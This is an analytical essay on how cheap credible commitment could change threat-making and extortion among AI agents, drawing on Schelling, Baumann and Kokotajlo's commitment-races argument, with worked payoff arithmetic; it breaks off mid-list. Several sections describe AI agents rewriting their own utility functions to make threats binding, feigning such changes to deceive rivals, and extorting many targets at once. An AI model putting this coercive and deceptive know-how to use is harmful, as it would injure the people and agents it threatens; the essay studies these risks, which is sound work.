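# Cheap credible commitment and threat-making among AI agents

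## Threats, credibility and why people find commitment costly

A threat is an announced plan to harm another agent unless it complies with a demand. Carrying out the harm usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so once the target has refused, the threatener has little reason to go ahead. A target who foresees this has little reason to comply. People get around this problem by committing themselves in advance, which means taking a step that makes the harmful act certain, or much more likely, even if they would later prefer not to do it. Such steps tend to be costly. Some writers argue that AI agents, meaning software systems that negotiate and act with little supervision, could commit at far lower cost than people can, and that threats among them would then benefit the threatener more often. Judging that argument requires knowing what people gain by bearing the costs of commitment, and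 why those costs are high.

### Why a bare threat is empty

Tobias Baumann gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. The demand is d = 1,000, the harm to the target if the threatener carries out the threat is h = 10,000, and the threatener's cost of carrying it out is c = 500. There are four possible outcomes.

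| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Reasoning backwards from the last move shows why the threat fails. Once Bob has refused, Alice gets $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she doesn't. If she cares only about money, she won't press it. Bob can work this out in advance, so he expects to keep $10,000 if he refuses and $9,000 if he gives in, and he refuses. Alice can work that out too, so she knows the threat will gain her nothing. The size of h makes no difference, because Bob expects Alice never to press the button and would still refuse if it could destroy a hundred times as much.

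Now suppose that before Alice speaks to Bob, she wires the button to fire at noon unless $1,000 has arrived, and Bob can see the wiring. He can end with $9,000 or nothing, so he pays. Alice ends with $11,000, and the button never fires. She dislikes losing $500 as much as before, but she has ruled out the outcome in the third row of the table, which Bob was counting on.

Bob need not be certain, either. If he thinks Alice will press with probability p after a refusal, refusing costs him p × h on average and paying costs him d, so he does better to pay whenever p is greater than d/h. With these numbers that is one chance in ten. A threat is credible, in the sense that matters here, when the other side believes it strongly enough to act differently, and a large h lets a fairly weak belief do the work. (The sum leaves out whatever happens afterwards. Baumann points out that giving in may cost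 Bob a good deal more than $1,000 if it encourages other people to threaten him.)

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the logic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He first put aside threats that need no commitment because they only report what someone would do anyway, such as a firm's warning that it will match a rival's price cut. Alice's threat does need commitment, because she has no incentive to press the button either before or after Bob refuses. She does have an incentive to bind herself to press it, because the threat gets her the money. So the more certain the harm is to follow a refusal, the less often it happens. The threatened act need not hurt the target more than the threatener. For example, a driver who threatens to ram an old car with a new one may succeed if the other driver believes the threat.

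### Extortion, retaliation and trade

Once Alice has wired the button, Bob's $1,000 resembles the price in an ordinary sale, because both of them prefer the deal to no deal. Baumann says that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. He tells them apart by comparing each outcome with a "default option", which he tentatively defines as what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. Alice's default is to leave the button alone.

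Trade leaves both sides better off than the default. An extortionist, like Alice, threatens to leave the target worse off than the default unless the target makes a concession. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it is a response to a harmful or uncooperative act. Baumann gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is sure to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500.

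The definitions depend on the default, and people often disagree about what the default is. Schelling mentions a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. If the default is that everyone goes on working at the old wage, the strike is a harm and the demand looks like extortion. If the default is that nobody owes any labour until the two sides agree on a wage, the union is declining a trade. Baumann has a harder case, laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default walk past, so the law technically extorts help from him, yet most people are glad to live under it. Baumann suspects that we really judge a practice by whether it makes the average agent better or worse off. This seems a fair account of why people condemn blackmail and accept courts. But an agent that means to refuse extortion while still accepting hard bargains will need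 a way to classify a particular demand when the two parties disagree about the default, and this account doesn't provide one.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

The standard illustration of commitment is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of definite choices from which neither driver gains by changing their choice alone. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium occurs. A driver can settle it by pulling off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window, because the other must then swerve or crash. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, says this works only if others can observe the commitment and the person who makes it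 cannot reverse it.

Schelling described such tactics as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". One is to burn one's bridges, which makes retreat physically impossible and leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid disaster. He compares this to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine concerned with which party to an accident could still have prevented it. A driver who is going too fast to stop leaves the other driver with the last chance to prevent a crash.

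A financial penalty for backing down can commit someone to a position, much as burning a bridge does. In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. The contract therefore binds the buyer only as long as the people who could release him are hard to reach or have their own reason to refuse.

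A party can also make a threat credible by staking its reputation on it. An insurance company's threat to go to court is more convincing than a private motorist's, because the company will face many more claimants, and they will hear whether it backed down. The tactic works only if others can see both the original stand and the final result, and if the party has future dealings to protect.

One can also hand the decision to someone who cannot yield. Schelling's examples are agents who cannot change their instructions, such as a messenger who can no longer receive new orders, and agents whose pay depends on carrying out the threat while someone else bears the damage.

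### What binding oneself costs

The political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) divides these costs into two kinds. Leaders *sink costs* when they spend something in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They *tie hands* when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, usually through "audience costs", the penalty that a leader's own public imposes for backing down.

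Alice's case shows how the two differ. Suppose she burns $300 in front of Bob. If he refuses, pressing leaves her with $9,200 and not pressing leaves her with $9,700, so she still prefers not to press. Burning the money can help her only if Bob was unsure what sort of person she is and takes it as a sign that she would press out of spite. Suppose instead that she signs an enforceable contract to forfeit a sum F if Bob refuses and she does not press. Pressing then leaves her with $9,500 and not pressing leaves her with $10,000 − F, so any forfeit above $500 (above c, in general) gives her a reason to press. If Bob pays, she owes no forfeit and has spent only what it took to make the commitment and prove it to him, a cost that later sections write as k.

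In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands also creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal. That result depends on treating the two signals separately, but real measures often combine them. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that a state pays for mobilisation whatever happens next, and that mobilisation also improves its chances if war comes. In his model, which includes both effects, some bluffing occurs in equilibrium.

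States can spend large, recurring sums to show resolve. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) gives the example of American nuclear weapons kept in allied countries. He cites a Defense Department figure of $384 million for building the special storage inside existing airbases, and estimates that one NATO nuclear base then costs about $260 million a year to maintain. He adds that the weapons carry a risk of accidents and loss of control. In August 2007, the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours while flying them across the United States, which led to a review of the nuclear bases in Europe.

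Quek also ran experiments on which kinds of cost make a signal believable. Sunk costs, tied hands and fixed future payments all raised credibility when the cost was high, but when it was low they did no better than a signal that cost nothing. However, a cost that the signaller pays now and can recover by carrying out the threat helped even when it was small. These experiments tested human judgement, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of agent. Still, if the expense is what persuades, the target of a low-cost signal will need some other evidence that the commitment is real.

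For states, the biggest drawback of commitment may be lost flexibility. If Alice has wired her button and Bob refuses anyway, because he is stubborn or never got the message, she loses $500 and destroys $10,000 for nothing. Schelling illustrated this danger with two people bargaining by post who can each sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives, and who end up bound to positions that cannot both be met.

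Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that this cost usually stops states from tying their hands at all. He reviews the devices that Schelling's followers thought they saw in the Cold War: deliberate risks of accidental war, alliance treaties, small "tripwire" garrisons, leaders who seem mad, and automatic retaliation. By his account, every alliance since 1945 has had wording loose enough to let a member stay out of a war, and no state has tried to gain credibility by giving computers the power to start one. He says that even the Soviet Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not have that power. Reiter is arguing against a view that many in his field hold, and his claim covers only commitments to go to war, where a mistake can be ruinous. He thinks states avoid these devices partly because some of them would work and force states into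 the wrong war. His argument is a reason to doubt that every agent will use a binding device as soon as it has one, though an agent that stands to lose only $500 has much less reason for caution than a nuclear power.

Reputation also has drawbacks and limits. A threatener who backs down is less likely to be believed next time, and one who carries out the threat may frighten off future trading partners. Baumann expects the effect on third parties to be bad for the threatener in most cases, but thinks this is far from clear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the reverse problem of how the United States could credibly promise *not* to use powerful AI against the survival of its rivals, and they find public pledges a weak way to do so. A pledge is credible only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain, but voters may not care to punish their leaders for breaking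 a promise to an adversary, and the officials who made it may be replaced. Threats have the same weakness, because a public relieved to have escaped a war may well forgive the leader who backed down.

Schelling considered what would happen if all these burdens disappeared. He imagined a culture in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so anyone can make a final offer by saying them. If only some people belong to that culture, and everyone knows who they are, the members have the advantage because only they can commit themselves.

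AI agents might come close to that position in three ways. An agent might change its own code so that it would carry out the threat even where it would now prefer to back down. It might show its code to the target so that the target could check the commitment directly. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* traces this idea to early discussions in AI safety. Or the agent might use an external binding device, such as an automatic trigger or a contract that a third party enforces.

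## The case that cheap commitment makes threats pay

The argument that AI agents will threaten one another more often than people do starts from k, what an agent gives up to make a commitment and prove it. For people, k consists of forfeits, garrisons and lost room for manoeuvre. An agent that can rewrite its own code and show the result to others might give up almost nothing, and some unprofitable threats would then become profitable. Proponents mostly argue this in words, but a little arithmetic helps show how much a fall in k would change.

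### Bullies and cowards

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gives a well-known version of the argument in *The Commitment Races problem*. It concerns "consequentialists", his term for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and so don't care how their present options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they usually give in to credible threats, even if the threatener created the situation on purpose. Bob was a coward in this sense when he saw the wired button and paid.

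The same trait explains why Alice, the bully, needs a commitment device. Without one, she would also follow her incentives and back down after a refusal.

Kokotajlo grants that concern for reputation usually restrains such agents. Even a consequentialist won't hand over lunch money to a bully if that invites much more bullying later. He expects trouble when the stakes are so high, or reputation matters so little, that this restraint fails. He then considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are rather rare among people today, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, should be no different. He gives five answers.

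The main one is that an AGI could make devastating commitments far more easily, since it could "just alter the code". People can't summon lifelong resolve at will. Kokotajlo's example is Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman who devotes his life to revenge only after his father is murdered. This is the claim about k, and most of the argument depends on it. It may underrate people's ability to commit, though. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits, which is equivalent to carrying out a costly threat, so human temperament already provides some commitment. The agenda adds that AI systems lack evolved signals such as visible anger, which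 could make it harder for them to be credible. Altering its code would still let an agent choose its commitment deliberately and set it at any strength.

Kokotajlo next argues that credibility will be easier too, especially in "acausal" bargaining, where agents respond to their predictions of one another's reasoning rather than to messages. If other agents can in effect observe your thoughts, they can see whether you are really committed, so you can't bluff. This argument depends on how readable the agents are, and an agent could be very good at binding itself while its reasoning stays hidden from everyone else.

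He also expects some AGIs to be harder to retaliate against than people are. That would lower c, what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, regardless of k. For example, Bob's counter-button would do nothing against a threatener whose assets he couldn't reach.

Concern for reputation may also do less to stop AGIs from giving in to threats. The threats may be larger, and an AGI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who will bully it if it shows weakness. If it expects no further threats, it has less reason to refuse the current one.

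Kokotajlo's last answer is that brutal threats and damaging fights do happen among people, especially under anarchy, and that we should want AGI to be less prone to them than we are. This is a reason to worry even if AGIs make threats only as often as people do, though it doesn't show that they would make more.

None of these answers comes with data. Kokotajlo calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and concludes that he isn't certain the problem is big, although in a September 2020 note he ranks it among the most important things to think about.

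### Rewriting one's own goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, propose that an agent altering its code would change its utility function, the rule that ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them. They build on Stephen Omohundro's 2008 suggestion that an AI might add a term that favours revenge even when revenge harms the AI itself, and then show the new function to its opponent.

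Suppose Alice is an AI and changes herself so that failing to press the button after a refusal is as bad for her as losing $600. Pressing leaves her with $9,500 and not pressing is worth $9,400 to her, so she presses. This penalty works like the enforceable forfeit in the previous section, except that nobody collects it, so Bob has no third party to pay to cancel it. Only Alice could cancel it, by changing herself back.

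Theorists usually expect an AI to protect its goals, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now, and an agent with different goals will usually do less to achieve the current ones. Miller and colleagues think three conditions cover most exceptions: the AI expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe its utility function at least in part. An AI that far outclasses all other agents does not care how they treat it, so it has no reason to change its goals.

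In the simplest case Miller and colleagues give, two agents must divide $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that has made any share below 80% enormously painful to itself will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents have made this change, they get nothing. An AI could defend itself the same way, by giving itself a large penalty for paying blackmailers, who would then have little reason to approach it. But the AI would first need to define blackmail, and Miller and colleagues note that it is hard to distinguish the demand for $80 from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

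They also point out that a blackmailer needs the victim to expect both harm after refusing and safety after paying. The second expectation can fail as easily as the first. Bob would be foolish to send $1,000 if Alice could ask for another $1,000 an hour later. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, describe the same difficulty between states. With no outside enforcer, a strong state that accepts a payment for peace can come back for more, and the payment may have made it stronger. So an agent that could cheaply bind itself both to carry out its threat and to stop after one payment would find targets more willing to pay.

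Miller and colleagues concede that an AI may find it hard to make others believe it has changed. The AI could best serve its original goals by convincing others that it had changed without really changing. Others know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake and worry about a hidden program that restores the old goals later. Both problems reduce the gain from changing. Self-modification may even undermine ordinary reputation, because an AI that breaks its word could win back trust by rewriting itself. It would then have less reason to protect its reputation, which would make that reputation less reassuring to others. This supports Kokotajlo's suspicion that reputation will restrain AGIs less than it restrains people, and gives a clearer reason for it.

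### What the threatener can expect to gain

Suppose the threatener binds itself, the target sees this, and the target gives in with probability p. The threatener pays k in every case. It gains d, the size of the demand, if the target gives in. If the target refuses, it must carry out the threat and lose c. Its expected gain is

pd − (1 − p)c − k,

which is positive when

p > (c + k) / (d + c).

The following illustration uses d = $1,000 and c = $500 from Alice's threat, with invented values of k.

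| Cost of commitment, k | The threat pays if the target gives in more often than |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | never pays |
| $700 | 80% |
| $400 | 60% |
| $100 | 40% |
| $0 | 33% |

Each $150 that Alice saves on commitment lowers the threshold by ten percentage points. If a target has an even chance of refusing, she should make the threat at k = 0 but not at k = $400. This is the core of the thesis, and it is correct but incomplete.

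But the threshold falls only to 33%, because free commitment removes k but not c. Slantchev (2014) writes in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that a threat costs the threatener something when it fails. A bound threatener can't escape that cost by backing down. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, the threshold would be 83% even with free commitment. Agents that can bind themselves at no cost therefore still have good reason not to threaten targets who usually refuse.

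Alice can also lower k per target without new technology, by threatening more people. If a single change to her code commits her to carrying out her threat against anyone who refuses, ten targets reduce the $400 to $40 each and the threshold to 36%. With a hundred targets the threshold is below 34%, almost as low as if commitment were free. c doesn't shrink, because she pays it again for every refusal. Baumann considers a similar change in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where the button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 of Bob's. If the ten don't band together to punish her, Alice can extort them separately with impunity, and Baumann suggests that ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, may be an example. If the ten coordinate well, she has less to gain from each of them and just as much to lose.

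AI might make coercion easier for reasons unrelated to commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than defences, coercion could become easier, more widespread and harder to detect. Better cyberattacks would make the threatened harm easier to prepare and carry out, which would encourage threats even among agents that are no better than people at committing themselves to follow through.

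### Bluffs and bound threats

A bluffer announces the same plan without binding itself. If the target refuses, the bluffer backs down and incurs neither k nor c, though it may lose some credibility. So a threatener deciding whether to commit should compare the result of committing with what a bluff would bring, not with getting nothing.

If one target in ten would pay when Alice bluffs, each bluff earns her $100 on average. To earn more than that by committing, she needs more than 40% of targets to give in if the commitment is free, and more than 67% if it costs $400. Committing therefore makes sense only if it persuades many targets who would not pay a bluffer.

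Whether bluffs work depends heavily on how easily targets can tell them from committed threats. If targets can observe an agent's reasoning, as Kokotajlo imagines, bluffs gain nothing and only committed threats work. Even if they can't, bluffs may be less convincing when commitment is available. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that visibly compels whoever casts it to tell the truth. Once everyone knows you could cast it before a business negotiation, they will distrust you if you don't. Similarly, a target may ask why a threatener that could easily have committed itself did not.

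If targets can't tell bound threateners from bluffers, cheap commitment has the opposite effect. A 10% chance of harm is enough to make Bob pay. If slightly more than one threatener in ten is bound, he should therefore pay all of them, and nearly nine bluffers can profit for each agent that committed.

The distinction also affects how much harm is done. When Bob refuses a bluffer, nobody loses anything, but when he refuses a bound threatener, the button fires. Replacing bluffs with bound threats would therefore increase harm if the numbers of threats and refusals stayed the same.

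### How much the target has to believe

In a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg described the threatener's task as making a costly threat sufficiently plausible to the victim. The abstract of *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists his four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. Only the first two are commitments in the sense used here. The other two create doubt, and how much doubt they need to create depends on the size of the threat.

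As before, Bob does better to pay if q × h is greater than d, where q is the probability he assigns to Alice carrying out the threat. If Bob already thinks there is a 15% chance that Alice is spiteful enough to press the button, he will pay with or without the wiring.

Miller and colleagues discuss an extreme case known as Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. A stranger demands a small payment and threatens an astronomically large punishment. If the victim simply multiplies probability by harm, a chance of one in a trillion that the threat is real may be enough to make paying the better choice. Someone making a threat that large against that kind of target needs no commitment device at all. (Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might change its utility function to become immune to such threats.)

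Cheap commitment therefore matters most where h is modest relative to d. If Alice's button destroyed only $1,250, Bob would have to be more than 80% sure she'd press it before paying $1,000 made sense. A show of bad temper probably wouldn't make him that sure, but code he can read and check might.

The same inequality shows that credibility affects the size of demands as well as their number. Bob would pay at most q × h, so Alice can ask for up to $500 if he gives a bare threat a 5% chance of being real, and nearly $10,000 if he is certain that a threat is real.

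An agent that can commit precisely can also bind itself to a lottery. Suppose Alice's device will fire with a probability of 15% if Bob refuses, and he can verify this. Refusing costs him $1,500 on average, so he still does better to pay. But a refusal now costs Alice only $75 on average. If commitment is free, the threat pays as long as Bob gives in more than 7% of the time, compared with 33% for a threat that is certain to be carried out if he refuses. So cheap commitment can't remove c, but when h is large compared with d, it can let the threatener risk only a fraction of c.

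Schwarz and Sonin model a related tactic between two countries, in which the aggressor takes visible actions that each carry a small chance of starting a war. They cite a result by Shavell and Spier that without commitment, a blackmailer who would lose by carrying out the threat can extract nothing, even if the interaction goes on forever. In some equilibria of Schwarz and Sonin's model, however, the aggressor extracts everything the victim has to gain from peace, even though a war would harm both. Slantchev's worked example gives a much smaller benefit. His defender must create at least an 80% risk of war to make a weak challenger back down, which leaves little room to scale the threat down, and the tactic widens the range of beliefs at which the defender will stand firm by only about three percentage points. The two results come from different models, but Slantchev's suggests that a threat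 that carries only a chance of war helps little when the target would back down only at a high risk.

### Baumann's three conditions

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann uses three ratios to assess threats, and he expects extortion to work well only if all three are favourable.

| Ratio | In Alice's case | Baumann's rough condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the threatener can gain against what it can lose, d/c | 2 | above 1 |
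| What the target saves by refusing safely against what it loses if refusal brings the harm, d/(h − d) | 0.11 | below 1 |
| Harm to the target against cost to the threatener, h/c | 20 | above 1 |

Baumann offers these as heuristics, without deriving the cut-offs, but two of them match the thresholds above. When k is zero, his condition that d/c be above 1 holds exactly when a threat can be worth making even if the target gives in less than half the time. His condition that d/(h − d) be below 1 holds exactly when giving in can be the target's better choice even if it is less than 50% sure that the threat is real.

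Baumann's test leaves out k, the cost of commitment, for simplicity. With k included, a threat pays at even odds only if d is greater than c + 2k. If k is $400, the demand must be above $1,300, so Alice's $1,000 threat fails this test even though it passes Baumann's. The two tests give the same result when commitment is free.

The condition on h/c seems to add nothing. If d is greater than c, and h is more than twice d, then h is already more than twice c. Slantchev rejects this kind of condition outright, calling it the "hurt-more criterion". He argues that a target compares its own loss from refusing with its own loss from complying, so the threatener's loss isn't part of the comparison. In his stylised version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union still backs down when war would hurt the United States twice as much as it would hurt the Soviet Union. The threatener's losses do affect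 whether it would really go to war, but a binding commitment settles that in advance.

Baumann partly agrees. He considers a button that would destroy all of Alice's own money along with Bob's, and says that using it for extortion probably wouldn't work, "even though there seems to be no fundamental obstacle". He is surely right if Alice can't bind herself. If commitment were free, the threat would be worth making if she were more than 91% sure that Bob would pay. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have made arbitrary credible commitments.

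### From more threats to more harm

A threat transfers wealth if the target gives in and destroys it if the threatener carries it out. The expected harm from executed threats is the number of threats, times the rate at which targets refuse, times h, the harm per executed threat. Easier commitment should increase the number of threats, but if it also makes them more convincing, it should reduce the refusal rate. If that rate fell from 30% to 5%, for example, the number of threats would have to rise more than sixfold for total harm to increase.

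But a lower k also makes it worthwhile to threaten targets who are more likely to refuse. Imagine 1,000 pairs like Alice and Bob, in which the target's chance of giving in is spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the threatener knows that chance. At k = $400, threats occur in only the 400 pairs above the 60% threshold. A fifth of those targets refuse, so 80 threats are executed and targets suffer $800,000 of harm. At k = 0, there are about 667 threats and a third of the targets refuse, so about 222 threats are executed and the harm is $2.2 million. The number of threats rises by two-thirds, and the harm nearly triples. These figures depend on the invented spread of targets and on holding each target's behaviour fixed.

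The size of each threat may also change. Baumann notes that when threats are expensive to make, threateners might make larger threats and demands. If Alice expects 70% of her targets to give in, she must demand at least $786 when k is $400, but only about $215 when commitment is free. So a fall in k could lead to many more threats, but their smaller size would offset some of the increase in harm.

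The refusal rate is the hardest of these quantities to predict. A purely calculating target that saw a binding commitment and had made none of its own would give in whenever h was greater than d, so the threatener would never have to follow through. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda explains how refusals can still happen. Its simplified threat game, where commitment has some cost, has two stable outcomes in which neither side randomizes: the threatener threatens and the target gives in, or the target stands firm and the threatener doesn't threaten. Each side prefers a different one. If each acts as if its preferred outcome will happen, the threatener commits to a threat that the target has already committed to refuse.

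## The case that early commitment becomes a race

When one agent has committed to carrying out a threat and another has committed to resisting it, each would have done better if the other had learned of its commitment in time to give way. Each therefore has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race, in which every agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. If he is right, easy commitment would lead agents to commit when they know least about one another.

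### Why each side wants to be first

The argument in *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that Kokotajlo calls bullies and cowards, which adapt to whatever commitments they know about. Suppose Alice and Bob must divide $100, as in Miller and colleagues' example. If Bob knows that Alice has bound herself to accept no less than $80, he can get at most $20. Each of them therefore gains by committing first.

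Waiting has advantages too, because an agent that studies its rival for longer will choose a better commitment. But the rival may commit first, and then the agent that waited has to adapt. Both agents therefore commit earlier and with less information than they would if they could agree to wait. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or grabbing most of it. Both gain if they keep passing, but each wants to grab the pot one turn before the other does.

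Commitments made in ignorance can clash. In Chicken, both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Repeated dealings don't necessarily remove the advantage of going first, either. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem, which shows that patient players who meet again and again can sustain a wide range of outcomes, some of them very unequal. An agent that commits first can push for the outcome it likes best. (The same theorem allows an even split, so it doesn't show that unequal outcomes are likely.)

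One objection is that a capable AI would see the disaster coming and choose a more sensible commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the AI would face pressure to commit before it had done the thinking needed to choose sensibly. It might be wiser than people in most ways and still make a mistake that nobody had anticipated. Another objection is that an AI persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would be persuaded by plenty of other rushed arguments, and would be too inept to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. This objection also seems to overlook that hurrying can be reasonable when an agent's rivals are hurrying.

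### What "first" means

Kokotajlo orders commitments by what the agents have learned about each other, not by the clock. Each agent learns about the others in its own order and makes choices along the way. A commitment comes "later" if the agent made it after learning about the other side's commitment and because of what it learned.

Suppose Bob correctly predicts that Alice will insist on 80 whatever he does, so on Monday he binds himself to ask for only 20. On Friday, Alice binds herself to insist on 80 without having considered Bob at all. Although she committed four days later, her commitment came first in the sense that matters, because his choice depended on hers and not the reverse.

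Thinking harder about a rival can leave an agent worse off, because it may discover a commitment and then give way to it. A fast thinker therefore doesn't automatically win the race, and may prefer not to find out what its rival has committed to. Clock time still matters when agents can't predict one another and learn of a commitment only when its maker reveals it.

### Clashes that neither side intended

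Kokotajlo's own example involves no greed. Two AIs think for a while about game theory, and each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

The two solutions define a reasonable deal differently. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best deal that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

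Fairness standards can differ by a lot. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, and Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 66.7 and Bob 33.3, so that each gets two-thirds of the most they could use. If Alice has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, she will ask for 66.7, he will ask for 50, and each will see the other as a bully. Committing to punish bullies can therefore be as dangerous as committing to bully, if the agents haven't agreed on what counts as bullying.

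Anthony DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave a simpler example in 2026. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Neither can immediately verify that the other has locked in its demand, so both may lock in 60%, leaving their successors with demands that total 120%. This can happen even if the AIs agree about what is fair, as long as verification takes time and each believes that 60% is a reasonable gamble.

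### Whether demands keep rising

One might infer from the race argument that each agent will raise its demand because it expects the other to do the same. The model below tests that inference, but it is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Alice and Bob divide 100, and each locks in a demand. With probability s, Bob sees Alice's lock before making his own and takes what is left. With the same probability, Alice sees Bob's lock first and takes what he leaves. Otherwise, neither sees the other's lock in time, and each gets what they demanded if the demands total 100 or less, and nothing if they don't.

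Suppose Alice has no idea what Bob will demand if she can't see his lock, and treats every figure from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The part of her expected gain that depends on her own demand x is

sx + (1 − 2s) × x(100 − x)/100,

and it is largest when

x = 50(1 − s)/(1 − 2s).

Once s reaches one-third, she should demand everything. The table shows what happens if Bob reasons in the same way.

| Chance s that the rival sees my lock first | Best demand | How often they clash | Average for each |
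|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | never | 50 |
| 0.05 | 52.8 | 90% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 56.3 | 80% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 66.7 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.3 | 87.5 | 40% | 30 |

Alice has a reason to ask for more than half only because Bob might see that she has locked in her demand and give way. Even a small chance of that does great damage, because if both demand 52.8, everything is lost. Real negotiators would probably find a way around such a small gap, so the model is harsher than most bargaining.

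These agents clash because they are wrong about each other. Suppose s is 0.2 and Alice knows that Bob will demand 66.7. If she asks for 33.3, they never clash and she gets 33.3. If she asks for 100, she gets it only when Bob sees her lock first, and she gets 33.3 when she sees his first, so she averages 26.7 and does better to ask for less. Demands stop rising once beliefs are right, and if both agents expect an even split, neither gains by asking for more.

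The exception is when Alice expects Bob to demand more than 75. That would leave her so little that she does better to demand everything and hope he sees her demand first. If each expects the other to demand everything, both are right and neither has a reason to change, so each gets 20 on average. Correct beliefs therefore prevent a gradual climb from moderate demands, but they don't help two agents who already expect each other to demand everything.

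### Cheap commitment in bargaining theory

That model forces both agents to lock in a demand. Economists have also asked what happens when agents can choose not to commit. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gave Schelling's ideas their first rigorous treatment. In its model, two bargainers choose their demands at the same time. Neither knows yet how much it would lose by backing down, but both know how likely the various losses are. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns its own loss and decides whether to back down. If neither does, they reach no agreement.

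Disagreement can occur in this model even though both sides would prefer a deal. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes Crawford's more surprising result that when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. A tough demand is then worth the risk because the other side can probably back down, so both sides make one. When commitments are likely enough to hold, the model also has efficient equilibria.

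*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) comes closest to addressing what happens when commitment is cheap. In its model, two agents share a fixed surplus, and both know how they would divide it if neither were committed. Before talks begin, each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to stay flexible or to incur a small positive cost k to try to commit to a share. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a successful commitment is irreversible. If only one agent is committed, the other can take what is left. If both are committed to incompatible shares, they lose the whole surplus.

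Most of their results rely on a weak assumption about rationality. Each agent discards any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the rival does, expects the rival to do the same, and repeats the process until nothing more can go. The results are as follows:

- If attempts never fail (q = 1), three outcomes survive. In two of them, one agent takes the entire surplus. In the third, conflict is highly likely.
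- If attempts can fail (q below 1), only one outcome survives, and conflict occurs with probability q².
- If commitment is free (k = 0), analogous results hold when agents also discard strategies that never do better than an alternative and sometimes do worse.

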